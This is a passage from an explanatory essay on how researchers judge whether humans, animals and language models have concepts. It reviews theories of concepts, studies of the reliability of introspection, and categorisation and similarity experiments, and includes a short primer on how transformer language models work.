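# Judging whether animals and machines have concepts when introspection and language are unreliable guides

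## Concepts and the usual evidence for them

A concept is what lets a thinker group things as the same kind and use that grouping in further thought. Someone with the concept of a tree can recognize that a birch and an oak are both trees, and can apply what they have learned about one to the other. Philosophers and psychologists have studied concepts mostly in adult humans, who can talk about what they think. Researchers now ask whether animals and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have concepts too. Animals cannot answer questions, and language models answer fluently whether or not they have anything like concepts.

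A person who has the concept TREE (writers on the subject put the names of concepts in capitals) can walk through a park and sort the trees from the bushes and lampposts. Asked what a tree is, they will probably say something like "a tall plant with a woody trunk". They can also think about trees that are out of sight, as when they plan a garden or worry about a forest fire in another country. All of these acts depend on the concept, but an observer cannot see the concept itself. The sorting could rest on height alone, and the definition could be a sentence remembered from school. The thought about the distant forest leaves no outward trace unless the person mentions it, in which case the observer's only evidence is a sentence.

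Even a careful experiment gives an indirect view of people's concepts. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree professionals from the Chicago area and 20 undergraduates to rate 48 species on a seven-point scale as examples of a tree. The students' ratings followed their familiarity with a species and almost nothing else, with a correlation of 0.88 (where 1 is a perfect match) after allowing for the other predictors. Familiarity made no reliable difference to the professionals' ratings, which rose with a species' height (0.54) and fell with its "weediness" (−0.59), meaning its tendency to grow where it isn't wanted, drop branches and make a mess. The tuliptree ranked eighteenth for the professionals and last for the students. The Amur maple ranked forty-sixth for the professionals but first for the students, although few of them had heard of it, presumably because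 they trusted the word "maple".

The ratings could mean that the two groups have different concepts of a tree, or that they share one concept but attach different information to it. Which description fits also depends on the task. In earlier work by the same researchers, landscapers who sorted the species freely often grouped them by use, such as street trees and shade trees, but used scientific groupings when they reasoned about unfamiliar properties.

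### Concept, category and word

A concept belongs to a thinker and is distinct from both the category it picks out and the word for it. The category of trees is the set of trees themselves, most of which nobody has ever thought about, and "tree" is an English word. People with anomia cannot name an object but still understand what it is and what it is for, so they have lost access to the word and kept the concept. The ancient Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus and did not realise that both picked out the same planet. Malt, Gennari and colleagues point out in *Where are the Concepts?* that not every language separates bottles from jars where English does, which makes it risky to infer a list of human concepts from an English dictionary.

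Shea (2024), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Concepts*, distinguishes concepts from conceptions. A concept of trees is the mental item that refers to them, and a conception is the store of information that item gives access to, such as what trees look like, which ones are a nuisance, and how they grow. In these terms, the students and professionals who gave the tree ratings could share a concept but have different conceptions.

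It is possible to respond to a category without having a concept of it. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l", but they can do so without representing those sounds in a way they could use in deliberate thinking. Psychologists use "discrimination" to mean responding differently to two kinds of thing, so even a thermostat discriminates between warm and cold rooms. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999) argued in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* that sorting is only one of several functions of concepts. Theorists disagree about which of the others a thinker must show to count as having a concept.

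### What kind of thing a concept is

Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, an item in the thinker's head that stands for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) illustrates the idea with Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and therefore comes to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. If her beliefs have parts that stand for Dave, Cathy, Ben and being taller, it is clear how the first two beliefs could cause the third. Reusable parts would also explain how a finite mind can think an unlimited number of different thoughts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that people can believe things they have never represented. For example, most people believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, though they have never considered the matter. He also describes a chess computer that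 can sensibly be said to think it good to get the queen out early, although its program contains no representation with that content.

On a rival view, a concept is an ability. Having the concept CAT, for example, might just be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Much of the support for this view comes from doubt that mental representations explain anything. Michael Dummett argued that we can explain how someone understands a second language by supposing that they translate it into their first, but we can't explain their understanding of the first by supposing that they translate it into a mental language, because the symbols of that language would need explaining in turn. Critics reply that the ability view explains little about how thinking proceeds from one step to the next, or why people can think so many new thoughts. They add that the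 best explanation of the ability itself may well involve representations.

Other philosophers hold that concepts are abstract objects, closer to the meanings of words than to anything in a head. They usually model concepts on what Gottlob Frege called "senses", which are particular ways of presenting a thing. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, yet a reader can learn something from being told so, which suggests that the two names present him in different ways. Christopher Peacocke accordingly counts two concepts as distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. He also thinks that no human will ever acquire some concepts, and that this makes little sense if concepts are items in people's minds. Defenders of mental representations answer that a type of representation can exist without any instance of it, much as a possible word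 can go unspoken. They also object that abstract objects have no causes or effects, so talk of a thinker "grasping" one is a metaphor that needs explaining.

The choice between these views affects what an experiment can show. If concepts are mental representations, behaviour is only evidence of something inside the thinker. If they are abilities, having a concept consists in showing the right pattern of behaviour, and the internal machinery only explains how the thinker does it. If they are abstract objects, no scan or experiment will find one, and a researcher can at most establish that a thinker stands in the right relation to it. The views can be combined, since a concept could be a mental representation that we classify by the sense it expresses.

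### What a concept contains

A separate dispute concerns the structure of a concept such as TREE. On the definition account, it consists of conditions that all trees and only trees meet, as BACHELOR is said to consist of UNMARRIED and MAN. Philosophers have found very few definitions that survive counterexamples, and this account does not explain why people are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. The prototype account easily explains this difference, because it holds that a concept encodes typical features. For TREE, these might be a trunk, leaves and a certain height, and a thing counts as a tree if it has enough of them. An exemplar account replaces this summary of features with a few remembered trees, perhaps the oak in the school playground and the pine at a grandparent's house.

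Both of these accounts say that people categorize things by resemblance, but people sometimes overrule resemblance. When shown a dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon, most adults and even children say that it is still a dog. The theory account explains this by treating the concept as part of a small theory of how things work, in which being a dog depends on something hidden that causes the usual appearance. But people's theories differ, and if a concept's content depends on the whole theory, it is hard to see how two people ever share a concept. Atomism, a minority position, holds that concepts like TREE have no internal structure and get their content from their connection to the world.

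According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers debated whether concepts are prototypes, exemplars or theories, but gradually accepted that people use all three, on different occasions and even for the same subject matter. Edouard Machery drew the radical conclusion that "concept" does not name a single kind of thing and that psychology should drop the term. Shea prefers to keep the term for the representation and to accept whatever mix of information is stored with it. This mixture makes it harder to design tests, because a thinker who stores a few good examples of trees may fail a test that looks for a rule. Many models of categorisation also assume that the best example of a category is its most average member, but in the tree ratings the professionals judged extremely tall trees to be the best examples.

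### Four routes of evidence

Researchers have four ways of gathering evidence about a thinker's concepts. One is introspection, which means learning about one's own current or very recent mental states in a way that no one else can. In the late nineteenth century it was the main method of scientific psychology, with manuals on how to observe oneself properly. But it led to disputes that psychologists could not settle, such as whether there can be thoughts without any sensory imagery, because each side had only its own introspections as evidence. By the 1920s psychology had abandoned introspection as its foundation. The entry on introspection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the later compromise, in which scientists treat what people say about their minds as data to be explained and do not take it at face value. Researchers have also run experiments on how far such statements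 can be trusted.

Verbal tasks also use words but need not involve introspection. Lynch and her colleagues had people rate trees without asking them to describe their own thinking. Other tasks record how fast a person confirms that a robin is a bird, or which properties they extend from one species to another. In the broad sense, anything a subject says or writes can serve as a verbal report if someone uses it as evidence about the subject's mind.

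Non-verbal behaviour includes sorting, choosing and searching. Some of the best-known animal evidence comes from birds that hide food and return for it later. In controlled experiments, the birds fetched perishable items first, and when a favourite food began to spoil quickly, they shifted towards recovering more of the food that lasted. Birds that had stolen food before moved their own if another bird had watched them hide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as evidence that birds have particular concepts, including those of food types and locations. Some philosophers would accept that the birds have representations but would not call them concepts.

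The last kind of evidence is internal activity. Brain damage can remove one patient's stored knowledge about a category and another patient's ability to manipulate that knowledge, which suggests that the two depend on different parts of the brain. Scans give a rougher picture of healthy brains at work. Even so, a decoder that Tang and colleagues trained in 2023 turned scans of people listening to speech into word sequences with roughly the same meaning as the speech.

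| Route | Adult humans | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | Yes, with disputed reliability | No verbal reports; a few trained non-verbal ones | Fluent statements about themselves, of unknown origin |
| Verbal tasks | Yes | No | Yes, in almost any quantity |
| Non-verbal behaviour | Yes | Yes, and the main source | Little that is independent of text |
| Internal activity | Yes, but mostly coarse or from injury | Yes, including recordings from inside the brain | Complete, for anyone who holds the model's files |

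Experimenters have designed rewarded tasks in which a macaque can communicate whether it has the impression of seeing something, as distinct from merely detecting it. This is an introspective report of a sort, but the macaque has to learn from the experimenter how to make it.

With adult humans, researchers can check different kinds of evidence for a concept against each other. A person who says that whales are mammals can also sort pictures while researchers scan their brain. Animals provide no verbal evidence, whereas language models provide a great deal, and researchers can also inspect the models' internal workings. But the models learned to produce words from text by people who already had the concepts in question. A good answer about trees may therefore reflect those writers' concepts more than any concept in the model.

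### Neural networks and language models

To say what the "inside" of a language model is takes a little technical background. A neural network is a computer program made up of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. For a given input, the outputs of all the units in one layer form a list of numbers, or vector, called the layer's activation. A layer with 4,000 units produces 4,000 numbers, which we can picture as a single point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Two inputs that the network treats alike at that layer tend to produce nearby points.

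An algorithm, not a person, sets the network's weights during training. It gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions or billions of repetitions, the network performs the task well, but its engineers still have no list of the rules it follows.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out the procedure. The text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token given those so far:

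P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a language model might assign the highest probability to "be". To write at length, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which every token has its own vector at every layer. The vector starts out generic, and each layer updates it with information from other tokens in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can therefore come to carry information about the class. The vector for "tree" would start out the same in "family tree" and "the tree lost its leaves", then diverge over the layers. A researcher who looks for TREE in a model therefore has to decide which layer and which sentences to examine.

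Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text over trillions of words, produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers try to make the model helpful, honest and harmless by training it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies. Post-training shapes how a chatbot answers, and it can also shape what the chatbot says about itself.

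None of this shows that a language model merely predicts words and so cannot have concepts. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does. A model's design and training data do set some limits in advance, including provable limits on what a transformer can compute. Within those limits, determining whether a particular model has anything that deserves the name TREE requires examining the trained network's answers and activations.

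## What people can report about their own concepts

There is much better evidence that people can accurately report their current thoughts than that they can accurately report the reasons for their judgements or the concepts behind them. All three sound like reports from the inside. Suppose someone sees an unfamiliar maple and calls it a tree. They might report a current thought, such as a mental picture of the maple in their parents' garden. They might give the reason for the judgement: "I called it a tree because it has a woody trunk." Or they might describe their concept of a tree, perhaps as anything tall and woody.

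People are good at reporting several kinds of current mental state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites experiments on people's ability to report how confident they are in a decision, whether they are rehearsing items in memory, and where their attention goes as they search a display.

Introspection doesn't reveal the structure of a concept, because it reaches only current or very recent mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the example of a person who can introspect a vivid memory of yesterday's walk but can't find out by introspection alone what they were thinking during it. A person's concept of a tree may last for decades, and it keeps its structure even when they aren't thinking about trees. When the walker pictures a maple, the picture could come from a stored definition, a summary of typical features or a handful of remembered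 trees. The walker can describe the picture accurately without knowing which of these it came from.

### Reasons people give for their choices

The best-known case against trusting people's explanations of themselves comes from a social psychology paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people use theories they share with those around them to find a plausible cause, and report that. The explanation may happen to be true. If it is false but the speaker sincerely believes it, psychologists call it confabulation.

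In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous experiment, which they presented to passers-by as a consumer survey, 52 people looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which pair was of the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the choices, according to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments.

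Their other experiments followed the same pattern. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. In another, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent more. They insisted that his accent had made them dislike him, when in fact disliking him had made them judge his accent more harshly.

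A false explanation does not reveal where it came from. To find out, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. The experimenters could calculate the true influence by comparing readers whose file contained the fact with readers whose file did not. They also asked a separate group of observers, who never saw the file, how such facts would affect their own opinion. The correlations were as follows:

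| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and true influence | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had shaped their view of her intelligence, but the observers did just as well (0.98), presumably because everybody knows that good academic credentials make a person seem clever. On the other three judgements, the readers and the observers were both wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

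In a follow-up, Beauvois and Cambon (1997) found that how accurately people reported the influences on their judgements depended on the task. Their reports missed the real influences when they had been forming an impression of someone, but matched them when they had been memorising the information. This is probably because people who had been memorising based both their judgements and their reports on the same common theories about what goes with what.

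The stocking study has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. Shoppers may have suspected that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking silly. The position effect is also less reliable than the study's fame suggests. Nakajima and colleagues list experiments in which people preferred the middle item, and one in which they preferred the item on the right only under time pressure.

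*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that critics of introspection have confused a mental process with its causes. A shopper who compared the knit of two pairs and chose one could describe that comparison correctly without knowing that position had influenced it. This is a fair defence of reports about a decision as it happens, but it does little to support reports about concepts. The structure of a concept is one of the hidden causes of a judgement, and the defence concedes that people may not know those causes.

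### Thinking aloud and short-term memory

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in an article in 1980 and a book in 1984. As Hurlburt (1990) explains in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, they began by observing that psychologists had never really done without verbal reports, since a subject who answers "yes" or "no" in an experiment is giving one. The useful question is therefore which reports to trust and under what conditions.

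Their answer rests on a model of memory in which whatever a person is attending to sits briefly in short-term memory, the small store that holds a phone number while one dials it. People can put this information into words directly. They therefore give the best reports while they work, by thinking aloud, or immediately after they finish, when short-term memory still holds much of the information and the cues for recalling the rest. If they are asked later, or about something they never attended to, they have to fill the gap by inference.

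Mental arithmetic shows the difference. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two", and an experimenter can reasonably conclude that they multiplied the ten and the seven separately. If the experimenter then asks how the person knew that six sevens are forty-two, the person can only say that they just knew, or offer a theory about learning it at school. On this account, the shoppers answered badly because the question "why?" invited them to theorise. They had not attended to position as a reason for choosing, so they had nothing about it in short-term memory to report.

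Hurlburt thought both sides had claimed too much. Nisbett and Wilson had generalised from a few kinds of mental process to all of them. Ericsson and Simon held that thinking aloud does not change the thinking, which Hurlburt could not reconcile with his own data. He trained people to notice what they were experiencing at the moment a beep sounded, and some took up to 30 minutes to describe a single second. They often reported experiencing several things at once, such as an image and inner speech, and a person talking aloud can express only one at a time. He did not ask them why they had an experience or whether it was typical of them.

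Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their studies did not show that people would be inaccurate if an experimenter coached them, alerted them in advance and interrupted them mid-process. Even then, people could report only what was in mind at the time. Someone who checks a plant against a rule they learned in a botany class has the rule in mind and can repeat it. But someone who recognises an oak at a glance is aware only of the answer and perhaps a few leaves, and would have nothing more to report if interrupted.

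### Categories that people can use but not define

Laboratory studies of concept learning test the third kind of report more directly, because the experimenter invents the category and so knows what a correct description of it would be. In a study published in 1920, the American psychologist Clark Hull had people learn made-up names for Chinese-style characters. All the characters with the same name contained the same small group of strokes, but Hull did not tell the participants this. They then learned new sets, in which the same names went with different characters containing the same strokes. As they moved through the sets, they named more of the new characters correctly before being told the answers, so they had learned more than the individual characters they had memorised. Yet some people who could name new characters could not say what the characters with a given name had in common.

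Hull's participants could at least have described the shared strokes if they had noticed them. Later researchers, among them Gregory Ashby and his colleagues, designed categories that are hard to describe even for someone who knows the answer. In a typical task, a striped disc appears on a screen and the participant presses one of two keys, A or B. The computer then shows whether the answer was right, and another disc appears. The discs differ in how steeply the stripes tilt and how wide they are. If we put both properties on a scale from 0 to 100, the rule might be:

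A if tilt > width; otherwise B

A disc belongs to A if its tilt is a higher number than its width, and to B if it is lower. A disc with a tilt of 70 and a width of 60 is an A, and so is one with a tilt of 30 and a width of 20, but swapping the two numbers in either case makes the disc a B. Neither property alone determines the category. If the discs are spread evenly over both scales, a person who calls every disc with a tilt above 50 an A will be right 75 percent of the time. Anyone who does clearly better than that on new discs must be using both properties. Many people manage it with enough practice, but they find it hard to explain how. "Steeper than it is wide" means little in ordinary speech, because tilt and width have no common unit. People may say that they went by feel, or they may state a rule about tilt alone that would have given them a lower score than they got. When the boundary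 depends on one property, as in "thin stripes are A", people can usually state it.

Ashby and his colleagues explain the contrast by proposing two learning systems in the brain, one that tests rules a person can put into words and one that gradually links what the person sees to a response. Critics reply that a single system could produce the same results if the two-property task is harder. On either view, a person can sort new items correctly without being able to describe the boundary. Whether they have a concept or only a well-trained discrimination depends on what else they can do with the grouping.

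### Whether the experimenters asked the right questions

A participant who fails to describe a category may still know more about it than the questions brought out. This problem arose in experiments from the 1950s, in which participants said words aloud and an experimenter murmured "good" after every plural noun. Participants began to produce more plurals, and the early investigators reported that they were unaware of the connection. Others later questioned participants at much greater length and found that everyone who had learned was aware of it. But long questioning can also suggest the connection to people who hadn't noticed it. Nisbett and Wilson added that participants had hardly anything else to notice in the task. They cited a variant with a better disguised connection, in which the participants believed that they were the experimenters, and extensive questioning found no awareness.

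In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John turned the objection into two requirements for a test of awareness. The test should be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that the person consciously knows, and it should cover the information that guided their behaviour. "What do these characters have in common?" can fail both requirements. The question is open-ended, and a person who cannot answer it might still pick out the right strokes from a page of alternatives. The question is also about a common element, but the person may instead have remembered several whole characters and named each new one after the one it most resembled. In that case, they could have reported the remembered characters if asked. Hull's result is therefore good evidence that people can use a category without a definition, but weaker evidence that they have no conscious knowledge of what they are doing.

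### Stated weights and fitted weights

Many studies from the 1970s and 1980s asked people how much each consideration mattered to them when choosing between options, then compared the answers with weights estimated from their choices. The two often disagreed, but the studies assumed that everyone adds up all the considerations, and many people don't. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison without that assumption.

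Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or between pairs of real movies, one of whose trailers they would later have to watch. Nine attributes described each option; for the homes these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. On the traditional model, a person gives each option a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the option's score on one attribute and each w is how much that attribute matters to the person, and then picks the option with the higher value. The researchers also fitted models with shortcuts, such as using only the most important attribute. The traditional model fitted best for just 40 percent of participants. After the choices, people stated the weights they thought they had used and said whether they had taken each of three shortcuts.

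The weights people stated were close to the fitted ones, with an average within-person correlation of 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for movies. About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported all three shortcuts, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

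Morris and colleagues also ran the test that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Other people saw all of a participant's choices and were offered a bonus for accurately estimating the weights behind them. Their estimates had average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below what the participants achieved for themselves. This gap is hard to explain if people know their own reasons only through common theories or by watching what they do. Experts had expected participants to be less accurate. The 147 decision scientists who were told about the home studies predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and none predicted more than 0.80.

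These results refute the claim that people have no insight into how they make choices, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the task named the nine attributes. Someone learning to sort striped discs, or a child learning what a tree is, has no such list and must discover which features matter. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate.

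### Using an introspective report

A researcher can usually accept a prompt report of an image, a word or a feeling of confidence as evidence of that experience, but of nothing more. Stated reasons need testing. If the walker says they call things trees because of their woody trunks, the researcher can show them a banana plant, which is tall and has leaves at the top but no wood. If the walker calls it a tree, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If they don't, the reason has passed the test, but a neighbour might have guessed it without any access to the walker's mind. Researchers can distinguish introspection from common knowledge by comparing a person's reports with an outside observer's guesses, and they can do the same with a language model's statements about itself.

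Asking people for reasons before they make a judgement can interfere with it, so it is safer to ask afterwards. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that people who think about why they like a painting come up with reasons that are easy to remember and sound plausible, and that this can disrupt the feeling they are trying to explain.

A person's definition of a tree shows what they believe about trees, which is part of their conception of trees, but they may never consult it when they sort plants. Ratings of similarity or typicality do not require a definition, but they still depend on words and on the person's understanding of the task. A person who cannot give a definition may still have the concept, since Hull's participants could extend a category to new characters without defining it. For the same reason, an animal's inability to describe a category is very weak evidence that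 it lacks the concept.

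## Separating concepts from words in human research

Because people often cannot define their own concepts, psychologists usually ask them easier questions, such as how good an example of a bird a robin is, and infer the concepts from the pattern of answers. Most of these tasks still use words, so a result may reflect the concept, the word for it, or how a person understood the question.

### Typicality, features and similarity

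The students and professionals who rated trees were doing a typicality task, in which people rate how good an example of a category something is. Experimenters may tell participants to ignore how much they like each item, so someone fond of penguins should still rate a robin as the better example of a bird. Rosch and Mervis, who did much to establish the method in the 1970s, reported that people give these ratings reliably and that the ratings predict performance in other tasks, such as how fast people confirm that a robin is a bird.

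A penguin is a poor example of a bird but still a bird, so a typicality rating does not show whether an item belongs to a category. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, therefore collected judgements of typicality and membership separately. They had 30 Princeton undergraduates decide whether items belonged to various categories, and 24 others rate how typical the same items were. The first group agreed about the membership of items with very high or very low typicality ratings. They disagreed about those in the middle, and some changed their answers between sessions. A chair is clearly furniture and a cucumber is not, but a rug is harder to classify. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories have no clear boundaries.

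Feature listing asks people to write down the properties of a thing. Tversky and Hemenway describe how people list very few attributes for furniture or tools, far more for a table or a hammer, and only a few more for a card table or a ball-peen hammer. Psychologists use the jump to identify the "basic level", at which people most readily think and talk about things. The lists are incomplete because people write what is easy to put into words and seems worth mentioning. Someone who writes that a robin has a red breast probably won't add that it has a heart, although they know it does.

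Similarity judgements avoid this problem because nobody has to name a property. People rate how alike two things are or choose which of two things is more like a third. With enough answers, a researcher can draw a map that places similar things close together, then look for groups or directions that make sense. A map of animals might have the birds in one corner and the sea creatures in another, even if no participant mentioned feathers or water.

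### Better and worse even numbers

Typicality ratings fall gradually from robins through chickens to penguins. Many psychologists took this as evidence for the prototype account, on which the concept of a bird is itself graded. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this inference on concepts with exact definitions. For example, a whole number is even if it is divisible by two, so no even number is more even than another.

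In the first experiment, people rated how good various examples were of ordinary categories such as fruit and vehicles, and of well-defined ones such as even numbers, odd numbers and plane geometry figures. In every category, they rated some members as better examples than others. Educated adults will say, for example, that 400 is a better even number than 798. A second experiment measured how fast people confirmed that an item belonged to its category, and they were faster with better examples in both kinds of category. The third experiment began by asking new participants whether membership was a matter of degree. They judged that being an odd number is all or nothing, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

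A graded rating therefore does not show that the concept behind it is graded. Armstrong and colleagues considered a two-part account, in which a concept has a core that determines what belongs and a separate procedure for recognising examples quickly. Someone might recognise 400 as even at once because it is round and familiar, but have to look at the last digit of 798. The ratings and reaction times would then reflect the recognition procedure, even though the core was an exact rule. Even with this account, they considered the idea of concepts as bundles of features too limited to describe what people have in mind.

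The result doesn't show that FRUIT has a hidden definition either. People disagree about whether some things are fruit, but nobody who understands even numbers disagrees about whether 798 is even. This disagreement over membership is the evidence that FRUIT has a fuzzy boundary, and typicality ratings add little to it. Similarly, if an animal responds more strongly to some members of a category than to others, that is little evidence that its concept is fuzzy, because a sharp concept combined with a gradual recognition process could produce the same pattern.

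### How many concepts of a finch?

Averages over many people can also hide differences between them. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, used similarity judgements to estimate how many versions of a concept share a single word. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through a website for small paid jobs. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person received one target, such as a finch, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals. For each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, they chose the animal more similar to the finch. Every pair came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their choice.

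People repeated their own answer 88 percent of the time, so they were not choosing at random. If everybody had the same concept of a finch and made only occasional slips, two people should match each other about as often as one person matches themselves. Marti and colleagues put average agreement between people at 50 percent. This figure needs careful interpretation because two people who toss coins also agree half the time on a choice between two options, and average agreement in a large group can hardly be lower. If 60 percent choose the penguin and 40 percent the whale, two people picked at random agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The reported figures go down to 33 percent, which is hard to explain as a simple rate of matching answers. The comparison suggests wide disagreement, but the researchers' main argument rests on a further analysis.

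For each word, a computer grouped participants who answered alike into clusters. Putting everyone in one cluster would be simple but leave disagreements unexplained, while giving each person their own would fit the answers perfectly but explain nothing. Marti and colleagues balanced these extremes with a statistical method called a Chinese restaurant process, which assigns people to clusters like diners who arrive one by one and choose a table. If six people are at one table and four at another, then on the setting the researchers used, the next person joins the larger table with probability 6/11, joins the smaller with probability 4/11, and starts a new one with probability 1/11. The method therefore favours a few large clusters before it takes any answers into account.

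The answers can outweigh this preference. With 88 percent reliability, two people who share a concept should differ on about 4 of the 36 pairs. If they differ on 15, the method can keep them together only by treating many answers as slips, so it will usually separate them. With up to 100 people per word, the method found between 5 and 13 clusters for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

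A sample will miss some of the rarer versions. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to work out how many species live in a place from the ones they have caught:

estimate = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of clusters seen, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 100 people form 10 clusters, of which 4 have one member and 2 have two. The estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. A birdwatcher who has seen several species only once has probably missed more species than one who has seen every species many times, and the same reasoning applies to clusters. The researchers used a refined version that also counts clusters with three and four members. If the example includes one cluster of three and one of four, the estimate rises to almost 15.

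They repeated the study with features. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The results were similar:

| | Similarity choices | Feature questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one's own earlier answer | 88% | 86% |
| Clusters per animal | 5 to 13 | 6 to 11 |
| Clusters per politician | 9 to 19 | 6 to 16 |
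| Estimated versions in the population | 6 to 50 | 6 to 66 |

Marti and colleagues report that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty different versions of its meaning. They consider this an underestimate, because they compared each target with only nine other things. But the formula is very sensitive to unusual participants. If two careless people had joined the sample in the example and each formed their own cluster, the estimate would have risen from 14 to 21. The probability that two randomly chosen people fall in the same cluster is more robust, because it depends mainly on the large clusters. It ranged from about 14 to 70 percent for animals and from 13 to 33 percent for politicians.

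Participants were mostly unaware of these differences. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, and believed they were in the majority even when practically no one had given the same answer. Their guesses did rise for the questions with the most agreement (the rank correlation between guessed and actual agreement was 0.45). People who assume that everyone shares their concept have little reason to ask what someone else means by a word.

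The clusters may not correspond to different concepts, however. Asked whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, a person who thinks about ancestry will say a chicken, and one who thinks about where animals live may say a whale, although both know that penguins are birds that swim in cold seas. Each could give consistent answers by applying the same standard to all 36 pairs. Because the repeated questions came within a single session, a standard adopted for that session would look as stable as a lifelong one. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on the respects in which people compare things, but reply that a difference in answers still shows some underlying difference. This is true, but the difference may be in how people compare the animals rather than in their concepts of them. The feature questions raise a similar doubt. Most people agreed that seals are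 slippery but disagreed about whether they are graceful, perhaps because they had different ideas of gracefulness rather than of seals.

The study gives good evidence that people have different conceptions of a finch, meaning that they connect different information with the word "finch" or weigh it differently, but much weaker evidence that they have different concepts of a finch. A follow-up could ask every participant to compare the animals by ancestry and then by habitat. If the clusters disappeared when everyone used the same basis for comparison, the original participants would have differed only in which basis they chose.

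### Tasks with fewer words

Researchers can reduce the role of words by giving people tasks that involve handling objects or pictures. In a 1999 study by Barbara Malt and her colleagues, speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named 60 household containers, such as bottles, jars and tubs, and also sorted them into piles by similarity. The three groups grouped the objects very differently when naming them, but sorted them in much more similar ways.

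If the names had revealed the concepts directly, people whose languages name the containers differently should have sorted them differently. Similarly, English separates a chair for one person from a sofa for several, whereas Chinese separates hard seats from padded ones, however many people they hold. This doesn't imply that Chinese speakers fail to notice how many people fit on a sofa. But sorting by similarity is also indirect evidence of concepts, because it shows which resemblances people notice when an experimenter asks them to look for some. Their everyday thinking about containers could still follow the names.

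In 2020, Martin Hebart and his colleagues used an even simpler task, in which participants saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, points out that people can do this without describing any property in words, and that the relevant property may change from one set of three to the next. The pictures showed 1,854 objects, which allow more than a billion combinations of three. The researchers collected 1.46 million choices from about 5,000 people online, or 0.14 percent of the possible combinations, and used a computer model to estimate the rest.

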